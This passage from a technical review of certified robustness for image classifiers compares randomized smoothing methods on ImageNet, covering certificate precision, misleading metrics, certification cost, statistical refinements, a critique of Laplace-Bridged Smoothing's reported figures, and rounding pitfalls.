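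A certificate is still useful for an image that may have been altered, although their conclusion about such images is correct. The certified ball surrounds the image that the classifier received. If an attacker moved the image there from less than the certified radius away, the original also lies inside the ball and gets the same class. For example, if the classifier labels a photograph "dog" with a certified radius of 0.8, no alteration smaller than 0.8 can have changed the label. If the label is wrong, either an attacker moved the image by at least 0.8 or the classifier was already wrong on the original.

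Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is safe if the attacker is known to stay within the certified norm. The disagreement is over whether that condition is worth studying, since nobody can force attackers to meet it.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the condition. (ℓp is the family of norms that includes ℓ2.) They acknowledge that it is too weak in one way, because real attackers have other options, and too strong in another, because it gives the attacker control over every pixel. But they consider it a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images have the same meaning, so a proof needs a simpler measure of similarity. In their view, robustness to small norm-bounded changes is the basis for robustness to other changes, and larger models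 won't automatically have it.

The case for proofs over tests is that later attacks broke a long series of defences. A deployed classifier can also compute certificates as it runs and abstain when an image doesn't get one.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't have to conflict. If images of different classes are always far enough apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and provably stable, but this doesn't provide a way to train it. DDS loses about six points of clean accuracy even at its lowest noise level. Lipschitz networks, which Mangal and colleagues consider the most promising approach, still misclassify more than 40% of unaltered ImageNet images.

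Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other defences. They offer no measurements of this effect, though they call for studies of how users understand certificates. Their objection seems stronger as a warning about how to describe certified models than as a reason to stop building them.

### How precise the published percentages are

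Certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample of images. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test smoothing methods on 1% of ImageNet's validation set, or 500 images, because certification is so slow. If the true share is p and the sample has n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a result of 71%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points with 1,000 images, ±4 points with 500 and ±9 points with 100. Differences between methods are even less certain. If two groups each test their method on a separate sample of 500 images, the interval for the difference is about ±5.6 points.

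Testing both methods on the same images narrows the interval for the difference between them, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of 500 images, the interval shrinks to about ±2.8 points. Other researchers can make this comparison later if the first group publishes the certified radius of every test image, not just the percentages.

By comparison, the failure probability of the certificates hardly matters. At the usual setting of 0.001, we should expect at most one invalid certificate per 1,000 images, which could inflate certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

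Choosing the best result after testing biases it upward. The bias is small when researchers pick the best of the usual three noise levels for each radius, because the results differ clearly, but it can grow when they try many similar settings. If nine settings were equally good and their results had independent standard errors of two points, the best would look about three points better than it is. Testing all nine on the same images correlates their errors, which makes the bias smaller. Choosing the setting on one set of images and reporting the result on another would remove the bias.

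Comparison tables also mix test conditions. Carlini and colleagues took the figures for earlier methods from the original papers, which used different test images and often ten times as many noisy copies of each image. The extra copies give the earlier methods an advantage at large radii.

#### Average certified radius

Some papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. This avoids choosing a radius, but Sun and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is a poor metric for randomized smoothing. The smoothing formula makes it easy to construct misleading cases.

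A classifier can have a higher average certified radius than another while leaving more images unprotected. For example, at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 noisy copies of each image, one classifier might get a unanimous correct vote on half of the images, for a radius of 1.6, and fail on the rest. Its average radius is 0.80. A second classifier might certify 90% of the images at a radius of 0.8, for an average of only 0.72.

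This is because the radius rises very steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Increasing an image's vote share from 99% to 100% adds about 0.5 to its radius at this noise level, as much as bringing a rejected image to an 84% share. A training method can therefore raise the average radius by concentrating on images that are already easy. Jang and colleagues' selection of denoised copies seems to have done this on CIFAR-10.

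An extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label. It is right on one ImageNet image in 1,000, and its votes are unanimous. Since the radius is proportional to σ, with noise of σ = 1,000 those images would have a radius of about 3,200, and the average over all images would be about 3.2. The methods in the earlier sections have averages of about 1.

### What a certificate costs

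Carlini and colleagues reported that DDS takes 1.5 seconds per image on ImageNet, using an A100 GPU and a batch size of 32. In May 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues reported 25.6 minutes per image for the same method. The first figure is the time to denoise and classify, while the second is the time to produce a whole certificate, which requires thousands of noisy copies of the image.

The wording of the first figure is ambiguous. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, 10,000 copies would take 4.2 hours. If a batch of 32 copies took 1.5 seconds, the certificate would need 313 batches and about 8 minutes. The second reading is much more plausible, because it agrees with other measurements:

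| Measurement of DDS or a close variant | Noisy copies | Time per certificate | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, smaller classifier | 10,000 | 3.9 min | 23 ms |
| Carlini and colleagues, 1.5 s per batch | 10,000 | 7.8 min | 47 ms |
| *DiffSmooth*, ResNet-50, one vote per copy | 10,000 | 9.4 min | 56 ms |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues, if 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 25.6 min | 154 ms |
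| Emmanouilidis and colleagues, if 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 25.6 min | 15 ms |

The timing table by Emmanouilidis and colleagues lists neither the hardware nor the number of copies, but they probably used 100,000 copies. Ordinary smoothing without a denoiser took 3.0 minutes, which would be 1.8 milliseconds per copy. That is close to the 1.2 milliseconds that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports for ordinary smoothing on an A100. With 10,000 copies, it would be 18 milliseconds per copy, which is very slow for a classifier alone. If they did use 100,000 copies, DDS would take about 2.6 minutes with 10,000.

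This remains a guess, because the settings may differ between rows of their table. DensePure took only 1.4 times as long as DDS, but Lei and colleagues measured a factor of 13.5 with five votes.

Cullen and colleagues complain that comparisons of this kind are rare, although users need them to choose a method. They point to VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition that provides shared code and prescribed computing environments. It covers methods that track the possible range of values through a network, but not smoothing or Lipschitz networks. They also note that other computing requirements matter besides total computation. Smoothing can spread its noisy copies over any number of GPUs, and each GPU only needs enough memory to hold the model.

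The test sets are small because certification is slow. At 7.8 minutes per image, certifying 1,000 images at one noise level takes 5.4 days on a single GPU. Narrowing the interval from ±2.8 points to ±1 would take about 7,900 images and 43 days.

#### Predicting without certifying

A service that uses a smoothed classifier doesn't have to certify every image. Once the researchers have certified a test set, the service only needs to find the class with the most votes.

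Carlini and colleagues use Cohen and colleagues' test of whether the leading class is significantly ahead. With a two-sided test at the 0.001 level, even a unanimous vote needs at least 11 copies. With 100 copies split between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. At 47 milliseconds per copy, processing 100 copies takes about five seconds, while a certificate from 10,000 copies takes almost eight minutes.

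Five seconds is still a long time for one photograph, since an undefended classifier runs only once. Using so few copies also makes abstentions more common.

A guarantee for a particular image requires a certificate, but often fewer than 10,000 copies are enough. At σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote of n copies proves the 97.7% probability needed for radius 0.5 once 0.977ⁿ falls below 0.001, which happens at about 300 copies. At σ = 0.5, 40 unanimous copies are enough for the same radius. Large samples are necessary for larger radii and for images on which some votes go to other classes.

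### Better statistics for the same votes

An ordinary confidence interval is invalid if we keep drawing copies and stop as soon as the bound is high enough, because each check provides another chance of a lucky streak. Horváth and colleagues' staged procedure solves this by dividing the failure probability among a few planned checks. Voráček used confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the procedure can stop at any time.

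*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* tests this approach on ImageNet with noise-trained classifiers at σ = 0.5. Average time per image fell from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, while certified accuracy was 45.6% at radius 0.5, compared with 45.4% for the standard procedure, and 34.2% at radius 1.0, compared with 34.6%. In the same comparison, ISS, an earlier method that varies the number of copies per image, took 109.9 seconds and certified only 41.0% at radius 0.5, so adapting the sample size doesn't help much if it is done poorly.

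#### Counting the runner-up's votes

The general smoothing formula, which bounds the runner-up class's probability separately, can also give a larger radius than the usual σΦ⁻¹(p) without running the network more often. This can happen when the votes outside the top class are spread across many classes.

The difficulty is that several bounds now have to hold at once. The safe approach divides the failure probability by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet, and this makes every bound looser. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the number of bounds by grouping classes:

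1. Draw 100 noisy copies. Put the top class and the runner-up in groups of their own and all other classes in a third group.
2. If the third group has more votes than the runner-up, take classes out of it and treat them separately until it no longer does.
3. Draw 10,000 new copies. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other group, dividing the failure probability by the number of groups.

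On ImageNet, three to five groups were typically enough. If the top class gets 6,000 of 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5, the runner-up gets 2,000 and the remaining classes share 2,000, the usual formula gives a radius of about 0.11, and grouping the classes raises it to 0.25. When the vote is unanimous, grouping can't raise the radius, and splitting the failure probability lowers it slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.16σ. A separate bound for each of 1,000 classes would lower it to 2.99σ.

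Delattre and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They report its certified accuracy only as a curve, and describe the result as a compromise between the two older kinds of interval, each of which does better at some radii. A large gain would be surprising, because Cohen and colleagues found that most votes outside the top class go to one other class.

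They also found an error in some earlier work that used the general formula, including Voráček's. That work divided the failure probability by two, as if there were only two classes to bound. But the sample itself determines which class is the runner-up, so the bounds can fail more often than stated.

#### Adding a Lipschitz bound

Delattre and colleagues also tried to close part of the gap between certified accuracy and the accuracy that classifiers keep under real attacks. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, the worst-case base classifier switches abruptly from one class to another at a plane. If the network's class probability has a Lipschitz bound L, it can't switch abruptly, because going from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 1/L. The smoothed probability in the worst case then changes more slowly, and the certified radius grows.

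The gain depends on how wide the ramp is compared with the noise. With L = 4, the ramp is 0.25 wide. For a top-class probability near one half, their formula enlarges the radius by about 18% at σ = 0.12, 4% at σ = 0.25 and 1% at σ = 0.5. The gain also shrinks as the vote becomes more decisive. At the noise levels common on ImageNet, L would have to be much smaller than 4 for the method to make a real difference.

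A valid L is also hard to obtain. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, multiplying its layers' bounds gave almost 10 billion. A search near the test images found no slope steeper than 19, but it could have missed one. When Delattre and colleagues used such estimates in their CIFAR-10 test, the computed radii came closer to the results of attacks. They describe those figures as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not an exact guarantee. They have no ImageNet results for this part of the work.

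### Replacing the noisy copies with an approximation

A method from April 2026, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), avoids running the network on noisy copies at all. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* claims formal guarantees for it, without special training and at about a tenth of the usual cost. It works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last layer of features changes with each pixel.
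2. Assume that the features change in proportion to the noise, as they would if the network were linear. The class scores under noise then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, whose spread comes from the slopes in step 1 and from uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Replace that Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.
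4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound and insert it into the smoothing formula.

Drawing samples from the Dirichlet distribution takes little compute, so certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9.

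The problem is the confidence bound in step 5, which in ordinary smoothing accounts for the limited number of votes from the real network. In LBS, the votes come from the Dirichlet distribution. More draws estimate that distribution's value more precisely, but they can't correct any difference between the distribution and the network.

The paper's theorem bounds the error of replacing the Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, and only when the Gaussian's spread is small. It doesn't bound the error of treating the network as linear, so it doesn't close this gap. The derivation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise vector for an ImageNet image has a length of about 194, whereas an undefended network's prediction can change within a distance of 0.5.

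The paper's own comparison makes the difference visible. These are the ImageNet results at σ = 0.5:

| Radius | Sampling, ordinary classifier | Sampling, noise-trained classifier | LBS, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 52.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 45.4% | 58.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 34.6% | 46.5% |

Certifying radius 0.5 at this noise level requires the correct class to win at least 84% of the votes. In sampling, an ordinary classifier met this threshold on 0.2% of images, but LBS reports 58.2%. Both figures can't be true of the same classifier, and the sampled one comes from running the actual network on noisy images.

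The LBS figures also can't be certificates for the ordinary, unsmoothed classifier, because attacks of this size reduce the accuracy of such classifiers to near zero. They are estimates for a linear stand-in for the network, so they don't belong in a ranking of certified accuracies.

A test on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Training on noisy images makes a network's real votes more consistent, yet it slightly lowered the certified accuracy that LBS reported. The paper attributes this to the approximation, which fits noise-trained networks less well. A sound method might underestimate the robustness of such networks, but it couldn't report high certified accuracy for a network that misclassifies almost every noisy image.

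### Rounding and predictable noise

The smoothing guarantee holds only if the program meets the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, so the noisy copies of the original and perturbed images have the same distribution, except that one is shifted by the attacker's perturbation. A computer rounds the sum of pixel and noise, and the possible results can depend on the original pixel value, so the two distributions no longer match exactly after the shift. In principle, a base classifier could use these differences to tell the original image from the perturbed one, and its votes could change more than the theorem allows.

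Cullen and colleagues point out that differential privacy, the source of the first ImageNet certificates, developed in a similar way, with researchers starting to study rounding problems and attacks that exploit computer arithmetic once developers had turned the theory into working software. They recommend that certified robustness researchers build a shared code library modelled on OpenDP, an open differential privacy project whose contributors check both the code and its proofs. The effect on published percentages is probably small, since nothing obvious in ordinary training would make a network rely on rounding traces, but a guarantee against every possible attack also has to hold in unlikely cases.

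The noise must also be unpredictable. The failure probability of 0.001 applies when the attacker chooses the image before the program draws the noise. If a service reuses the same noise for every request and an attacker learns it, the attacker can search for an image that gets the wrong result with that noise.
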